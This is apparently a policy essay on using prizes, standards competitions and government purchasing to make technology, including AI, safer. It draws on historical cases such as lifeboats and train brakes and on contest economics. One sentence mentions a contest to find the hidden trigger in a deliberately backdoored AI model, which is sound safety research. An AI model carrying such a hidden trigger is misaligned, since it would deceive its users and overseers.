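# Prizes, judged competitions and government purchasing as ways to make technology safer, and their use for AI

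## What prizes, standards competitions and first purchases are

Governments can change what an industry builds without ordering it to. They can promise money to whoever solves a stated problem, hold a public contest and adopt the winning design as an official standard, or buy a new product before ordinary customers will. The British Parliament offered a prize in 1714 for an accurate way to determine longitude, after poor estimates had caused several shipwrecks (Kalil, *Prizes for Technological Innovation*, 2006). Aviation, spaceflight and vaccines have since had prizes or purchase commitments. In *Federal Prize Competitions* (2021), Crawford and Wulkan urged US agencies to consider contests on the safety and security of AI systems.

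An inducement prize is a reward that a sponsor announces in advance for whoever meets a stated goal. The Ansari X Prize, for example, offered $10 million to the first team to fly a pilot and the weight of two passengers to an altitude of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks, without government support. A recognition prize, such as the Nobel, rewards work already done. In a standards competition, judges compare designs in public and the winner becomes an official standard. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose a new encryption algorithm this way.

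The other instruments involve buying something. An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy, or to top up the price of, a product that meets a specification once it exists. *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms* (Clancy, Esche and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a $1.5 billion fund to subsidise future purchases of pneumococcal vaccine. A golden carrot is a similar arrangement in which buyers pool their money, run a contest, and pay the winner for each qualifying product it delivers, as US electric utilities did for an efficient refrigerator. A first order, or first-mover procurement, is a purchase of a new or safer product before an ordinary market for it exists. In the 1980s, for example, the US government ordered cars with air bags for its own fleet. A purchasing rule sets a condition that a product or supplier must meet to be eligible for government purchases. In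 1993, President Clinton directed federal agencies to buy computers that met the Energy Star limits on power use.

### Why a market may supply too little safety

Manufacturers will spend on a safety feature as long as customers will pay for it. This works tolerably when the customer is the person at risk, but when the harm falls on someone else, neither the buyer nor the seller has much reason to pay for safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, gives the example of an AI system that enables sexual images of people without their consent. The harm falls on the victims and is not included in the cost of developing the product. Prizes, purchase commitments and first orders let a government pay for safety on behalf of such third parties. But they impose no cost on a firm that keeps selling the more dangerous version, which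 is the main argument for following them with a legal requirement.

Even a customer who wants safety may be unable to recognise it. The economist George Akerlof described in 1970 how this can ruin a market. Buyers who cannot tell a sound used car from a "lemon" offer an average price, and owners of sound cars stop selling. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants decided when to rely on AI systems whose quality they could not see. They used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when they were common. Partial disclosure steered participants away from the bad systems, but even with full disclosure they relied on AI less than would have been best for them. A standards competition or a purchasing rule addresses this problem directly, because a competent tester examines the product and private buyers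 can use the result. A prize helps only if the sponsor publishes the test and other buyers trust it.

Rivals can also copy a safety advance without having paid to develop it. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators captured only 2.2 percent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and Kalil takes this as a sign that firms do less research than would be best for society. An inducement prize or an advance market commitment gives the inventor some of the value that would otherwise go to others. In a standards competition, the organiser wants every firm to copy the winning design, so entrants must want something other than exclusive sales, such as reputation.

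Going first can also be expensive, because a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful one. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that one AI developer's accident could devastate the whole industry, so each developer can take less care while its competitors bear most of the losses. A purchasing rule reduces the pressure to do so, at least for government sales, because every bidder has to meet the same condition. A first order or a golden carrot guarantees one firm enough sales to justify the expense of starting production.

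Competition does not always work against safety, however. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a company that sells access to a language model to several competing firms. The company must spend on safety before it bargains with each firm over the fee, and the firms keep part of the gain, so it may spend less than would be best for the industry or for market welfare. The competing firms tend to spend more than would maximise the industry's joint profit, because accidents in this model cost them money directly and a firm with fewer accidents can take sales from its rivals. Much therefore depends on who pays for accidents. The model leaves out catastrophic risks, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) acknowledged that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking. The claim that companies underinvest in AI safety rests mostly on theory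 and on evidence from other industries.

### Push funding, pull funding and regulation

Economists divide public support for innovation into push funding, which pays for the work in advance, and pull funding, which pays only for results. Research grants are push funding, while prizes and advance market commitments are pull funding.

The difference is clearest when a project fails. Kalil gives the example of the X-33, a test vehicle for a reusable spacecraft. NASA gave Lockheed Martin more than $900 million to build it, then cancelled the programme after problems with the fuel tanks, and nobody expected the company to return the money. The X Prize Foundation would have owed its entrants nothing if no one had reached the target. It also passed on its own risk of having to pay the $10 million purse, by financing it with a $1 million insurance policy. The foundation reports that the contest drew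 at least $100 million of private investment, ten times the purse.

That risk passes to the entrants, who must find the money to compete and wait for a payment that may never come. Private firms also pay more than governments to borrow, as Clancy and colleagues point out, so a long wait makes pull funding expensive and can shut out capable teams that have no cash. Kalil's extreme example is a prize for a breakthrough in high-energy physics, which would require physicists to raise billions of dollars for a particle accelerator before they could enter.

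| Instrument | Who pays, and when | Who loses if the product fails |
|---|---|---|
| Grant or research contract (push) | Government, as the work proceeds | Mostly the government |
| Inducement prize | The sponsor, once someone meets the target | The entrants |
| Standards competition | Entrants fund their designs; the organiser funds the judging | The entrants, and later the users if the judges miss a flaw |
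| Advance market commitment or golden carrot | The buyers, for each qualifying product | The developer |
| First order | Government, as a customer | The maker and the government, which may own a fleet of poor products |
| Purchasing rule | Sellers, who may recover the cost in the price | Sellers that redesign a product and still lose the contract |
| Mandatory standard | Sellers and their customers | Sellers and their customers |

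Many programmes mix push and pull. Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for Covid-19 vaccines, combined research money with purchase commitments. NASA's programme for commercial cargo flights to the International Space Station paid companies fixed sums for reaching agreed milestones, which helped SpaceX, then a new company, enter the market.

Clancy and colleagues suggest that a funder choose between the two by asking whether it can state the problem, specify what would count as a solution, and tell in advance who is most capable of delivering one. The case for an inducement prize or an advance market commitment is strongest when the funder can specify the solution but cannot pick the team. A funder that knows the capable teams but cannot describe the solution should lean towards research contracts and managed research programmes. They give AI safety as an example of a problem whose solution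 is hard to specify, since a policymaker may know that AI systems pose risks without knowing what a verifiably safe system would look like or how to test for it. This is a serious obstacle to any large prize for "safe AI", but less of an obstacle to a contest on a narrow, measurable property.

Regulation sets mandatory standards, which bind every seller, including those that would never enter a contest or bid for a government contract. Most of the cost falls on firms and their customers. In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum level of safety raises investment in safety, but a strict minimum also cuts profits, which might slow adoption or push the model provider out of the market. Major legislation also typically takes years, while the best AI systems improve from month to month. A prize or a purchase can start sooner, but it reaches only those who choose to take part.

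### From a target to a mandatory standard

A safety improvement has to get through several stages before a whole industry uses it. Someone sets a target, preferably as a performance specification, which states the required result and leaves the design to the entrant. Teams submit entries, judges test them, and a winner receives the award. A manufacturer then has to produce the winning design in quantity, and customers have to adopt it. If most of the industry follows, the design becomes a de facto standard, which no law requires. A legislature or regulator may then make it mandatory for all sellers, whoever the buyer is. Some instruments come in at a later stage: a first order usually concerns a product that already works, and a purchasing rule acts mainly on adoption.

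Leaving the design open can matter a good deal, because an unconventional design may win. In 1919 the hotel owner Raymond Orteig offered $25,000 for a nonstop flight between New York and Paris. Charles Lindbergh won the prize in 1927 by flying alone in a single-engine plane, although the conventional wisdom when Orteig made the offer was that the flight needed a heavy plane with several engines and a large crew.

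A prize with a clear target and willing entrants may still have no winner. In 2004 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could complete a desert course. No vehicle finished, so DARPA paid no prize money, but the race showed how much the technology still had to improve. A year later DARPA offered $2 million, and five teams finished.

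An award does not put a product on the market either. Scaled Composites won the Ansari X Prize, whose stated purpose was low-cost commercial transport of people into space, in October 2004. Virgin Galactic, which built on the winning design, did not fly its first commercial mission until 2023. DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016 got further toward adoption because it had the support of a buyer. Seven teams, each given $750,000 by DARPA to build its entry, competed with machines designed to find and repair software flaws without human help. The winning machine, Mayhem, earned its team $2 million. The Defense Department then gave the team an $8 million contract to bring Mayhem to production and, in 2020, a $45 million contract to deploy it on several of its networks. Together, these contracts were worth nearly six times the roughly $9 million DARPA had spent on prize money. Even so, deployment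 by one customer is some way short of a standard for the software industry.

A government also cannot safely start by guaranteeing demand for a technology that isn't ready for production. The Energy Independence and Security Act of 2007 required US fuel suppliers to blend rising volumes of biofuel into what they sold. Corn ethanol, which manufacturers already knew how to make, met its required volumes through 2022. Cellulosic ethanol, which comes from the fibrous parts of plants, still needed scientific and engineering advances. It fell far behind its required volumes, and the Environmental Protection Agency had to lower them repeatedly.

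Any measure of success, at any stage, also has to exclude what would have happened anyway. What remains is the additionality of the prize or purchase. Clancy and colleagues note that a prize adds little where grants already fund plenty of work towards the same goal, and that public money may be unnecessary where ordinary profits are attractive enough.

### The scale of US federal prizes

Prizes are a very small part of what the US government spends on research. Crawford and Wulkan, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, counted 814 federal competitions between 2010 and 2020 in the archive of Challenge.gov, then the government's site for such contests. The prize money totaled about $243 million, or roughly $300,000 per competition. That was about 0.02 percent of federal research and development spending over the same period, which was about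 $1.3 trillion. These figures are approximate because the archive is incomplete, the total leaves out the cost of running the contests, and Crawford and Wulkan describe the money as "offered" in one place and "awarded" in another.

Only 71 of the competitions concerned AI, with $21 million in prizes between them. The number has grown since, and for 2024 alone CSET found 27 competitions on AI or cybersecurity, worth about $36 million. The Department of Defense sponsored 19 of them. The government tends to award larger sums in other ways. In September 2026 the Department of Energy opened a competition to develop a fault-tolerant quantum computer, with planned funding of up to $215 million, close to the eleven-year total for prizes (Graham, 2026, *Energy launches quantum computer development competition*). The department will pay firms as they reach milestones.

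U.S. federal agencies get their general authority to run prize competitions from the *America COMPETES Reauthorization Act of 2010*. Many agencies had no such authority before. The provision, *Prize competitions* (15 U.S.C. § 3719), allows the head of any federal agency to award prizes that stimulate innovation relevant to the agency's mission. The agency must have the whole cash purse appropriated or promised in writing before it announces the contest, which protects entrants against a sponsor that runs out of money. Awards over $1 million need the agency head's approval, and a purse over $50 million requires 30 days' written notice to two congressional committees.

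Entrants must accept the risks of taking part and waive most claims against the government. They keep their intellectual property unless they agree in writing to give some of it up. This makes entry more attractive, but it also lets a winning company keep its safety method to itself unless the agency negotiates a licence.

Federal budget law makes advance market commitments harder to fund than prizes. Prize money remains available until the agency spends it, but ordinary appropriations generally lapse after a period that Congress sets. If an agency promises to buy something that may not exist for years, the money could lapse before the purchase. Clancy and colleagues suggest that an agency may need an outside body to hold the fund.

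## How the size and shape of a reward decide who competes

A sponsor has to decide how large a prize to offer, how many teams to admit, and whether to give the whole sum to one winner. A simple economic model named after Gordon Tullock describes how entrants respond to these choices. It is a good starting point, although real entrants often want things other than the prize money.

### A contest between equals

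In Tullock's model, each entrant chooses how much to spend, and its chance of winning equals its share of everyone's spending. An entrant that spends $2 million while its rivals spend $8 million between them has a one-in-five chance. Losers get nothing back. *The theory of contests*, a survey of this literature, covers both equal and unequal rivals, but the equal case is enough to show how prize money affects entrants.

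Suppose winning is worth V, one entrant spends x, and its rivals together spend Y. The entrant's expected profit is V·x/(x + Y) − x. It keeps spending until one more dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when V·Y/(x + Y)² = 1. With n equal entrants, all spend the same amount, so Y = (n − 1)x and therefore x = (n − 1)V/n². Together they spend (n − 1)V/n. Each wins with probability 1/n, so its expected profit is V/n − (n − 1)V/n² = V/n².

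For a prize of $10 million, the formulas give these results:

| Entrants | Each spends | All together spend | Expected profit of each | Profit after a $0.3 million entry cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2.5 million | $5 million | $2.5 million | $2.2 million |
| 5 | $1.6 million | $8 million | $0.4 million | $0.1 million |
| 6 | $1.39 million | $8.3 million | $0.28 million | −$0.02 million |
| 10 | $0.9 million | $9 million | $0.1 million | −$0.2 million |

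The last column covers the case where each team must pay $0.3 million to take part, for example to build something it can submit. Five teams can cover that cost, but a sixth would push every team's expected profit below it, so only five enter.

A bigger prize attracts more teams, but the number of teams grows only with the square root of the prize. At the same entry cost, a $20 million prize would attract eight teams, and a sponsor who wanted ten would have to offer $30 million.

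The model also implies that entrants never spend more in total than winning is worth. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) reports that 26 teams spent over $100 million competing for the $10 million Ansari X Prize. Under the model, winning would have been worth about $104 million. Later sales and reputation could explain much of the gap between that value and the prize, although some teams may have overrated their chances and some backers may not have been seeking a profit. Where customers will not pay for safety, entrants can expect fewer later sales, so a sponsor should expect less private spending per dollar of prize than the X Prize attracted.

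The model also assumes that entrants have all the cash they need and don't mind risk. It assumes that someone always wins, but nobody finished DARPA's desert race in 2004.

### How many entrants, and how many prizes

As the table shows, extra entrants raise total spending a little but reduce what each one spends. An entrant spends most, a quarter of the prize, when it has exactly one rival. A sponsor who needs one excellent design rather than ten fair ones may therefore want few entrants. The economist Curtis Taylor argued in 1995 for restricting entry to research contests because a crowded field weakens each entrant's incentive. In some later models the ideal number is two, according to *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011). A small field also costs less to judge.

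Many sponsors nonetheless invite everybody. In 1418 the office in charge of building Florence's cathedral held an open contest to design its dome. After more than a year of deliberation, it chose the entry of Filippo Brunelleschi, a goldsmith and clockmaker. Netflix received submissions from 5,169 people and teams when it offered $1 million for a 10 percent improvement in its film recommendations. If nobody knows which approach will work, more entrants mean more attempts, and the sponsor needs only the best one.

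Boudreau and colleagues tested these two effects against each other with data from TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests. Competitors had 75 minutes to solve three problems, and software scored their answers. TopCoder divided the several hundred entrants into virtual rooms of up to 20, gave every room in a division the same problems, and ranked people within their room. Room sizes varied, partly because some people registered but did not turn up. The researchers could therefore compare rooms of different sizes that worked on the same problem, adjusting for the competitors' skill ratings. They had data on 9,661 such contests across 645 problems, nearly all with 15 to 20 competitors.

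Each extra competitor lowered the average score in a room by about 4.6 points, against a mean of 283. The best score fell by about 5.5 points per extra competitor on problems from a single branch of programming, which usually had a standard method, but rose by about 2.2 points on problems that combined several branches. The two kinds of problem could differ greatly in difficulty. On a card-stacking problem that needed only simple mathematics, 82 percent of the answers were correct, while only 47 of the 338 people who opened a basketball problem that mixed geometry, graph theory and mathematics solved it.

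Even on the mixed problems, the average score fell as the number of competitors in a room rose, so a larger field meant more weak entries along with a better winner. The effects are modest and cover a narrow range of room sizes, and competitors risked only 75 minutes of their time rather than a company's capital. Still, the results support inviting a few capable teams when the goal is to make a known safety test cheaper, and opening entry to everyone when the goal is to find an unfamiliar kind of flaw.

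*Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* corrects an earlier theoretical claim that every entrant makes less effort as the number of rivals grows. The most expert entrants may work harder, because more rivals raise the performance they have to beat. The TopCoder data give this little support, since the highest scores fell the most as the number of competitors in a room grew, but Boudreau and colleagues caution that the points system could have produced that pattern.

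A sponsor can also attract more entrants by splitting the prize money. Suppose it offers two prizes of $5 million instead of one of $10 million, and chooses the second winner from the remaining teams by the same rule as the first. Five teams would then spend $1.35 million each instead of $1.6 million, because a team that misses the first prize could still win the second. Each team's expected profit would rise to $0.65 million, enough for two more teams to enter at the same entry cost. With seven teams, each would spend about $1.1 million. The sponsor would get two more approaches, while total spending would fall slightly, from $8 million with five teams and a single prize to $7.7 million.

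In 2001, Benny Moldovanu and Aner Sela analysed when to offer several prizes in a contest whose entrants differ in ability and know only their own. A single first prize brings out the most total effort if the cost of effort rises in proportion to effort, or more slowly. Several prizes may do better if each further improvement costs more than the last, because a larger first prize then draws little more effort from the strongest entrants, and the same money can do more to encourage those behind them. Removing the last few failures from a system is often harder than removing the first, so safety contests may well benefit from splitting the prize money. Splitting can also help when entrants are risk-averse, since they value a better chance of winning something.

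Splitting a prize can also reduce the secrecy that a contest encourages. In the forum post *AI safety prizes*, OscarD (2026) points out that rivals hide early results and waste effort repeating each other's intermediate steps. OscarD suggests offering smaller prizes for partial results, on condition that the winners share those results.

### Money and prestige in English farm machinery

It is unclear how much prize money matters. TopCoder offered cash in only about a third of its algorithm contests, and its executives saw little difference in performance in the contests without it. Competitors cared about their public rankings, and firms such as Google and Facebook encouraged some job candidates to get a TopCoder rating.

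The best long record of prize competitions comes from the Royal Agricultural Society of England, which held competitions for farm machinery at its annual shows between 1839 and 1939. Inventors submitted 15,032 entries, and the society gave 1,986 awards. It announced its cash prizes and medals a year in advance, and its engineers tested the machines in the field. Brunt and colleagues compared the announcements with the number of entrants in each category and with British patents.

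On average, a cash prize was worth about a third of the sale price of one winning machine. Manufacturers complained in 1848 that even winning did not cover their expenses, but they still entered. Doubling the prize money in a category brought about 7 percent more entrants, while each additional medal brought about 12 percent more. When Brunt and colleagues separated the number of cash prizes from their average value, they found that doubling the number brought about 23 percent more entrants, while more valuable prizes brought slightly fewer. Manufacturers apparently wanted the society's approval, which they could advertise, regardless of how much money came with it.

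That approval was worth advertising partly because the judges could refuse it. In 1877 the society offered a gold medal for a machine to bind sheaves of corn, and the judges withheld it because no entry worked well enough. They awarded it a year later to an improved machine by the American manufacturer Cyrus McCormick.

It is less clear that medals attract more entrants than money does. In one estimate, a gold medal brought 53 percent more entrants, but the effect shrank and lost statistical significance once Brunt and colleagues accounted for cash, since the society tended to offer both in the same categories. Their records also contain only 16 gold medal announcements.

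More entrants do not necessarily mean more invention. Over the whole century, the prizes had no detectable effect on patents. An effect appears only between 1856 and 1872, when the society rotated its prizes among three groups of machines on a fixed schedule. This period is the fairest test because the society could not aim its prizes at fields that were already busy. An additional medal was associated with about 8 percent more patents, and about 18 percent more patents whose owners later paid to renew them. Doubling the prize money was associated with less than 1 percent more patents. Here, too, the estimates for medals in general weaken once the analysis accounts for prize money.

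Brunt and colleagues found no sign that inventors had merely switched from one kind of farm machine to another. But inventors knew in advance when prizes would be offered for their category, and some may have delayed a patent until then. So there is good evidence that the prizes attracted competitors, but weaker evidence that they led to inventions that would not otherwise have been made.

### The Baldrige award and its 820-to-1 ratio

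The Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award, which Congress created in 1987 to improve the quality and productivity of American companies, carries no cash. Its supporters often cite an estimate that the programme's benefits were 820 times its costs. NIST's *Baldrige Program Impacts* still gives the figure, and Arbel's *Catalytic Regulation* (2026) uses it to support a proposal for a "Presidential Frontier AI Safety Medal". If the ratio were sound, it would strongly support using prestige as a policy tool.

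It comes from a survey by Link and Scott (2011) for *Economic Evaluation of the Baldrige Performance Excellence Program*, a study for NIST. They approached the 273 organisations that had applied between 2007 and 2010, and 45 replied. They asked each organisation to imagine that the programme's criteria for good management had never existed. It then had to estimate how much it would have needed to spend to become equally well managed, and how far its earnings and its value to customers would still have fallen short, as a percentage of sales. Link and Scott multiplied the answers by 3.563, the ratio of all the applicants' sales to those of the 45, assuming the 45 were representative.

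The spending that applicants said they had avoided comes to only three times the costs of the programme and of applying. Adding the estimated gain to customers raises the ratio to 107, and adding the applicants' own extra earnings raises it to 820. Almost all of those earnings come from a single group of respondents. The earnings estimate rises from $58.5 million in 1990 to $17.3 billion in 1991, then declines over the five-year schedule that Link and Scott assumed for all such gains. The gain to customers does not change in 1991, so the increase could come from one very large organisation that reported higher earnings but no gain for its customers. The group of respondents accounts for about 84 percent of all the benefits in the calculation. Without it, and with everything else unchanged, the ratio would be about 135 to 1.

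Even 135 depends on managers' guesses about what would have happened without the criteria, and the managers who replied may have been the most enthusiastic. Some of the extra earnings may also have come from competitors, which would be no gain to the economy as a whole. Link and Scott call their estimate conservative because they count all the programme's costs but leave out organisations that used the criteria without applying. The journal version, Link and Scott (2012), *On the social value of quality*, gives a range of 351 to 820, where the lower figure counts only the 45 respondents. An earlier evaluation for NIST gave 207 to 1, on the assumption that the whole economy benefited as much as the members of a professional society for quality management.

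None of these ratios isolates the effect of the medal. The survey question was about losing the criteria, which an organisation can use without competing. The award has also lost most of its appeal to the manufacturers it first attracted. Forty-five applied in 1988 and three in 2010, when most applicants were health care organisations.

Arbel's second example is a US workplace safety scheme. Its members may fly a flag at their site, and their injury rates are about 50 percent below their industry's average. But safe workplaces are the most likely to apply for such a flag, so the comparison cannot show how much safer the scheme made its members.

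### Khan's case against prizes

The economic historian Zorina Khan doubts that prizes deserve their reputation. In *Inventing in the Shadow of the Patent System*, Khan (2014) compared nineteenth-century prize winners and patent holders. The prize winners tended to come from more privileged classes. Their awards were largely unpredictable and had no relation to the invention's commercial success.

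A later study, Khan's *Prestige and Profit* (2017), examined several thousand prizes offered by the Royal Society of Arts in London between 1750 and 1850. Inventors of things that would sell usually patented them and ignored the society, which at first refused prizes to patented inventions. This left the society to choose among ideas with less commercial promise. It eventually called its efforts "futile" and began to lobby for a stronger patent system.

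Some of the best-known success stories also look worse when examined closely. According to Khan, in *Inventing Prizes*, Louis Daguerre never had a French patent on the photographic process that the French government bought from him in 1839, and he obtained the money by lobbying. Economists have nonetheless cited the purchase as a model of a patent buyout. John Harrison solved the longitude problem in the 1750s but waited until 1773 for part of the reward, after a bitter dispute over its conditions.

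Patents have drawbacks too, which is why many economists became interested in prizes. A Fine Theorem (2015), an economics blog, lists litigation, the higher prices that patent holders can charge, and the ways patents can hinder later inventors. The agricultural competitions also partly answer Khan. The Royal Agricultural Society let inventors hold a patent and win a prize for the same machine, so those with valuable inventions had no reason to stay away. Established manufacturers even objected to the newcomers the prizes attracted, and complained in 1855 of "an undue stimulus to competition". The Royal Society of Arts made inventors choose between a patent and a prize, and may have failed largely for that reason.

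Commercial success is also an odd basis for awarding a safety prize, which exists to reward things that customers undervalue. A patent rewards an inventor through sales, so it does little for someone who invents a protective device that nobody wants to buy. It also lets the owner keep competitors from using the device, even though the public would benefit if more companies adopted it.

Khan's finding that awards were unpredictable is harder to answer. In Tullock's model, entrants spend money because it improves their chances of winning. If the judges' choice has nothing to do with the quality of the work, better work doesn't improve an entrant's chances, so each entrant does best to spend as little as possible. A larger prize would then attract more entries without increasing the effort put into each one.

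### What a purse can buy from AI developers

Incentive prizes are small relative to what frontier developers spend. A hypothetical company that spends $10 billion a year would spend the Ansari X Prize's $10 million in about nine hours and the $300,000 of an average federal prize in about a quarter of an hour. Even a $100 million XPRIZE, which the podcast Resources Radio has described as among the largest incentive prizes in history, would cover less than four days. A company also can't count on winning. With five equal entrants, a $10 million prize justifies spending $1.6 million each, which might pay for a few engineers but would hardly persuade a company to delay a major release.

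Arbel answers that a reward only has to affect where a developer's next dollar goes, not match the developer's budget. Arbel writes that OpenAI publicly promised its safety team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, but left the team with 1 to 2 percent. When so little goes to safety, a modest incentive could make a visible difference. This argument supports the tax credit Arbel has in mind better than it supports a prize, because a credit pays a known share of whatever the company spends, while a prize pays nothing to a company that comes second. The OpenAI example also suggests that money was not the main obstacle, since the company already had the computing power and used it for other things.

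OscarD expects cash to motivate independent, academic and non-profit researchers more than staff at these companies, and mentions a $50,000 contest to find the hidden trigger in a deliberately tampered AI model. In Tullock's model, five equal entrants would each put about $8,000 worth of effort into such a contest, and fifty would each put in about $1,000. That is enough for a doctoral student to give up some evenings, but too little for a laboratory to hire anyone.

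Larger projects shut out people who cannot afford a year of unpaid work, unless the sponsor pays finalists in advance, as DARPA did in its Cyber Grand Challenge. If the task needs a frontier model or a lot of computing power, the sponsor will also have to arrange access. An outsider who wins still cannot make a developer use the result.

Prestige might attract the developers' own staff. Arbel argues that AI researchers already compete for citations and benchmark rankings, and that companies would value an award that helped them recruit. In the discussion under OscarD's post, one commenter thought a large sum of money mattered little, and recalled that a book review contest had attracted better writers than some essay prizes that paid very well. Another replied that money can help a new prize gain prestige.

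A company as a whole is more likely to respond to the prospect of sales, whether a sponsor guarantees them or an award helps to bring them in. The makers of ploughs and reapers accepted prizes worth a fraction of one machine because they had many more machines to sell and farmers took the society's judgement seriously. A safety medal would help an AI developer in the same way only if it influenced which models customers chose.

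## Setting a safety target and testing the entries

A prize makes entrants work harder at whatever the judges measure. If the judges measure only part of what makes a machine safe, entrants may neglect the rest, and a generous prize can then produce a worse machine than no prize would. Sponsors of three older contests, for lifeboats, train brakes and aircraft, faced this problem.

### Why entrants neglect what nobody measures

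*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is the standard analysis, though it concerns employees rather than contestants. Its best-known example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill basic skills and spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and communication. The opponents can be right even if the test measures basic skills perfectly, because the harm is to the skills it doesn't measure.

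A contest can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a railroad wants a brake that stops a long train quickly and smoothly, without throwing the rear cars against those in front. The brake's value is the number of weeks spent on stopping power multiplied by the number spent on smoothness, so a brake that has only one of the two is worthless. A team of engineers is willing to work for 10 weeks without a prize and divide the time as the railroad asks. A prize would persuade them to work for 14 weeks.

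| Reward | Weeks on stopping power | Weeks on smoothness | Value of the brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prize | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Prize for the shortest stop | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Same prize, with a pass mark for smoothness that takes four weeks to reach | 10 | 4 | 40 |

If the prize rewards only the shortest stop, the railroad gets four more weeks of work and a useless brake. Adding a pass mark for smoothness makes the prize worthwhile, but the railroad then needs at least a rough way to measure smoothness.

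The example is extreme because every week spent on one task is a week lost to the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom give a formula for milder cases. If the measurement is exact, the best bonus for an extra hour on the measured task is the value of that hour minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. Suppose an extra hour on stopping power is worth $100 and displaces half an hour of work on smoothness, worth $160 an hour. The best bonus is then $100 − $80, or $20. If it displaced a full hour, the railroad would do better to offer no bonus. But if work on one task made the other easier, a bonus for the measured task would improve both.

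Unlike employees, contestants often hope to sell what they build, so they will attend to qualities the contest doesn't measure if customers notice them. But customers often cannot judge safety, so market demand helps a safety contest less than it would help a contest for a faster plane.

Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the remaining tasks to another. A sponsor could similarly offer a prize for the measurable part of a safety problem and fund work on the rest through grants.

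### The 1851 lifeboat prize

In December 1849 the lifeboat at South Shields, in north-east England, capsized, and 20 of its 24 crew drowned. In October 1850 the Duke of Northumberland offered 100 guineas (about £19,000 in today's money, as estimated in HM Coastguard's *Saving lives by design*) for the best model of a lifeboat. The notice listed four faults of existing boats: they did not right themselves after capsizing, were too heavy to launch and move easily, drained slowly, and cost too much. Builders sent in 280 models and plans, including boats without bottoms and a boat that ten men would propel by pumping water.

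A committee scored the models out of 100, and Lifeboat magazine's *Sketch of the Progress Made In the Construction of Coast Life-Boats* reproduces its list. Rowing was worth 20 points and sailing 18, because a lifeboat must be able to get off the beach to save anyone. Self-righting was worth only 6, although the notice had listed the lack of it as the first fault, and cost carried no points. James Beeching, a boat builder from Great Yarmouth, won with 84 points. His boat could right itself, but one that could not might have scored up to 94 and beaten it.

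The judges had only models and drawings to assess. Captain John Ross Ward inspected lifeboats for the National Life-boat Institution, the charity that came to run most of Britain's lifeboats. In an 1862 talk, Lifeboat magazine's *Lecture on Life-Boats*, he praised the judges' care but said he believed that none of them had ever been out in a lifeboat in high surf.

Their list also encouraged a dangerous design. It gave points for low weight on land, but a lifeboat needs weight at sea to keep moving through the waves. Beeching and several others solved this with tanks that took in water at launching. After its ballast was improved, his first boat served at Ramsgate for years. But in 1852 two of his other boats capsized and failed to right themselves, and several men died. Water had leaked from the ballast tanks, and the air chambers at the ends, watertight in the prize model, had been turned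 into storage lockers with doors. The judges could not have found either fault by examining the model.

The committee had not recommended the winning boat for general use. It asked one of its members, the naval shipwright James Peake, to combine the best features of the entries. Lifeboat magazine's *Life-Boats of the National Life-Boat Institution* describes how the government built a boat to Peake's design, with an iron keel and solid ballast instead of water, and modified it after experiments and a trial in a gale. The Duke paid for several more, and the institution ordered others only after Ward had taken the Duke's boats out in heavy seas the next winter.

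About twenty years after the prize, 210 of the institution's 232 boats could right themselves. By then 32 self-righting boats had capsized with 367 men aboard, and 15 died, according to Lifeboat magazine's *Value of the Self-Righting Property In Life-Boats*. Eight boats of other kinds had capsized with 140 men aboard, and 87 drowned. Those eight include the South Shields disaster that prompted the prize, but even without it the death rate is 58 percent, compared with 4 percent for the self-righting boats. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the new boats, because half of their capsizes happened during practice, the institution gave its crews good life-belts, and Ward's earlier count left out Beeching's first boats. Still, these differences can't easily explain such a large gap.

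James Bremner, a clergyman, recommended self-righting lifeboats in 1792 after experiments, but nobody built one until Beeching did almost sixty years later. That gap makes it hard to argue that one was about to appear without the prize. The prize was only one reason the design spread. The Duke also became the institution's president in 1851 and bought boats with his own money, and many of the old boats were rotten and needed replacing.

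Around 1900 the institution stopped favouring self-righting boats over other types and gave crews a considerable say in the choice. Crews in Norfolk and Suffolk, for example, used large sailing boats to reach wrecks on distant sandbanks. No single scoring list could have suited both them and the rowing crews elsewhere.

### Train brakes at Burlington

American railroads sent freight cars over one another's lines, so a company gained little from fitting its cars with a brake that other railroads did not use. *Air Brakes for Freight Trains* (Usselman, 1984) reports that 92 percent of US passenger cars had automatic air brakes in 1889, compared with less than 8 percent of freight cars.

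The leading design came from George Westinghouse. Compressed air in a pipe along the train kept the brakes off. When the engineer let air out of the pipe, a valve on each car released stored air into that car's brake cylinder. A committee of the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia had tested an early version in 1873, on a locomotive with seven passenger cars, and thought it deserved a medal.

The brake committee of the Master Car Builders' Association, a railroad trade body, tested brakes on 50-car freight trains on the Chicago, Burlington and Quincy Railroad in 1886 and 1887. Instruments recorded the speed and the shock at the rear of the train. A 1904 account, reprinted by Menrva Books (2012), describes some of the tests. In one, a train of loaded and empty cars had to go down a two-mile slope at a steady 15 miles an hour. In another, which only Westinghouse and one rival, Eames, had the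 brakes to attempt, the testers split a moving 25-car train in two. After a misunderstanding of orders, the rear half of the Eames train ran into the front half and damaged two cars.

The long trains exposed a fault in Westinghouse's design that hardly mattered on trains of seven cars. Air escaped only at the front of the pipe, so the front cars braked well before the rear ones, which then ran into them. By the autumn of 1887 Westinghouse had widened the pipe and changed the valve so that each car let air out of the pipe into its own brake cylinder. The brakes then came on at almost the same time along the whole train.

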